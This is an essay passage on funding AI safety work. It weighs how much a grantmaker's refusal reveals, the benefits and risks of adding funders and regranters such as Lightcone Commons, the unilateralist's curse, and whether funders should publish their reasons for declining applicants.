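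How much a refusal reveals about an applicant's quality also depends on how much money the funder had. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications to a blogger's grant programme. The blogger said he had turned down many great ideas because of conflicts of interest, a shortage of money or a lack of time to evaluate them properly. If 30 percent of the applicants were good and every winner was among them, 25 percent of those declined would still be good. A refusal from this programme is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is poor. The same is true in other fields where money is scarce. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reported 12 grants from nearly 500 applications.

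A refusal from Coefficient should count for more, since it has far more money and is looking for new projects. But it expects to decline many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals because it needed the staff to seek out founders for projects that nobody had proposed. Some good applicants may therefore never get a decision.

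The donor can also investigate declined applicants. If the donor's check is as accurate as Coefficient's and its mistakes are independent of Coefficient's, a declined applicant that passes has a 53 percent chance of being good. The check is less informative if the donor consults the same experts, because they will probably repeat their mistakes.

Some donors never ask whether anyone has already declined a project. Linch reports that several told a colleague they had funded projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would also fund them, but more slowly. In several cases the fund had already declined, so these donors were unknowingly overruling it without hearing its reasons.

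### Dividing the work among funders

Coefficient itself argues for more funders. Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If such a group caps Good Ventures' share at just under half, each dollar from someone else lets it accept almost another dollar from Good Ventures. Outside donors can also support work that Good Ventures avoids or that needs a particular kind of funder. For example, a European policy group may be more persuasive with European money. Coefficient therefore believes that the grants it recommends to outside donors can usually be two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, but it has also missed opportunities. It admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making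 some.

More funders help less if they all think alike. Twenty donors who follow Coefficient's recommendations add money, and perhaps a more varied donor list, but no new judgments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), worries that the newly rich will give to safe, easily understood projects or to bureaucratic regranters that all make the same mistakes. Mowshowitz isn't neutral, because he is an evaluator for the platform he was promoting, and evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct.

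Independent judgment also takes time. Mowshowitz had to consider more than 200 applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, although the fund expected each recommender to work about 30 hours. That allows at most nine minutes per application. He spent longer but still thought the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their interests. It also reuses applications that groups have already sent to some other funders, which reduces the extra paperwork.

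Regranting works well for small and urgent projects. On Lightcone Commons, a donor can give a regranter a budget, and the regranter can then pay a project $10,000 immediately. If the project receives money in the next funding round, the first $10,000 refills the regranter's budget. Regranting is less useful for controversial projects, because critics can still blame the original donor, as Moskovitz learned from the Boudin affair. Funds can also be cautious even when several people make the decisions. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said he was proud of the system he had helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but thought the fund had been "risk averse".

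Small funders are better placed to support controversial grantees because they have fewer other grants that a scandal could damage. They can also find new groups that a large funder would overlook. Todd suggests that small donors support promising organisations that need less than $250,000 and then introduce the best ones to Coefficient. This works less well for a controversial group, because Coefficient may refuse to take over when the group outgrows its first funders. The group could then stay small however good its work is.

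Small funders may also be too bold. Critics often treat AI safety as a single movement, so a scandal at one grantee can hurt groups that never shared a funder with it. Suppose a grant has a 10 percent chance of causing a scandal that reduces the value of the field's $1.78 billion in expected 2026 grants by 0.1 percent. The expected damage is $178,000, but a funder with a $6 million portfolio bears only $600 of it. That funder should consider the $177,400 that falls on the rest of the field before deciding that its small size makes the grant safe.

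Publishing reasons for refusals would solve much of the outside donor's problem. But Linch argues that funders may hold private information, that explanations take time to write, and that the risk of public criticism could discourage good applicants. A published refusal might also lead to more refusals if other funders copied it. These are strong objections to publishing a verdict on every applicant, particularly on individual researchers, who have no press office to respond for them.

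Funders could instead publish the kinds of work they won't consider. If Good Ventures said it didn't fund a certain kind of policy group, other donors would know that a refusal in that category didn't reflect the applicant's quality, and nobody would have to discuss a particular applicant. Moskovitz fears that such details would give critics more to attack. But openness can also attract donors. Habryka believes that GiveWell's detailed public reasoning was one reason Moskovitz came to trust the people who later advised him. GiveWell had an easier task because it could publish evidence about a health charity without revealing anyone's private conduct.

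### Do more funders mean less restraint?

The most serious objection to all these remedies is that a harmful project needs only one funder to approve it. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five independent funders will approve it.

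By the same arithmetic, having more funders also helps good projects that look strange. If each funder has a 30 percent chance of recognising such a project, its chance of being funded rises from 30 percent with one funder to 83 percent with five. If good and harmful projects are equally common, five funders are better than one unless the damage from a harmful project is more than about three times the benefit from a good one.

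A reply to Linch from Manifund's side compared AI safety grants to early investments in start-ups, where finding one huge success matters more than avoiding many failures. Another commenter pointed out that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do further harm, for example if the grantee alienates officials or publishes dangerous information. The Manifund reply then gave two examples of funding 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of damage each and the rest achieve nothing, for a net gain of 600. In the second, two are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of damage each, for a net loss of 1,000. Nobody knows which example AI safety resembles more, and the answer probably varies within the field. A study of how often AI systems make mistakes is unlikely to do great harm, while a project that handles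 dangerous biological information could.

Funders should share evidence of danger more freely than opinions about quality. A donor who likes a project that other funders declined should first judge the work independently, then ask those funders whether they know of any misconduct or serious risk to others. If they do, the donor should ask for the evidence. If they only thought the project was mediocre or disliked its politics, the donor can reasonably go ahead.
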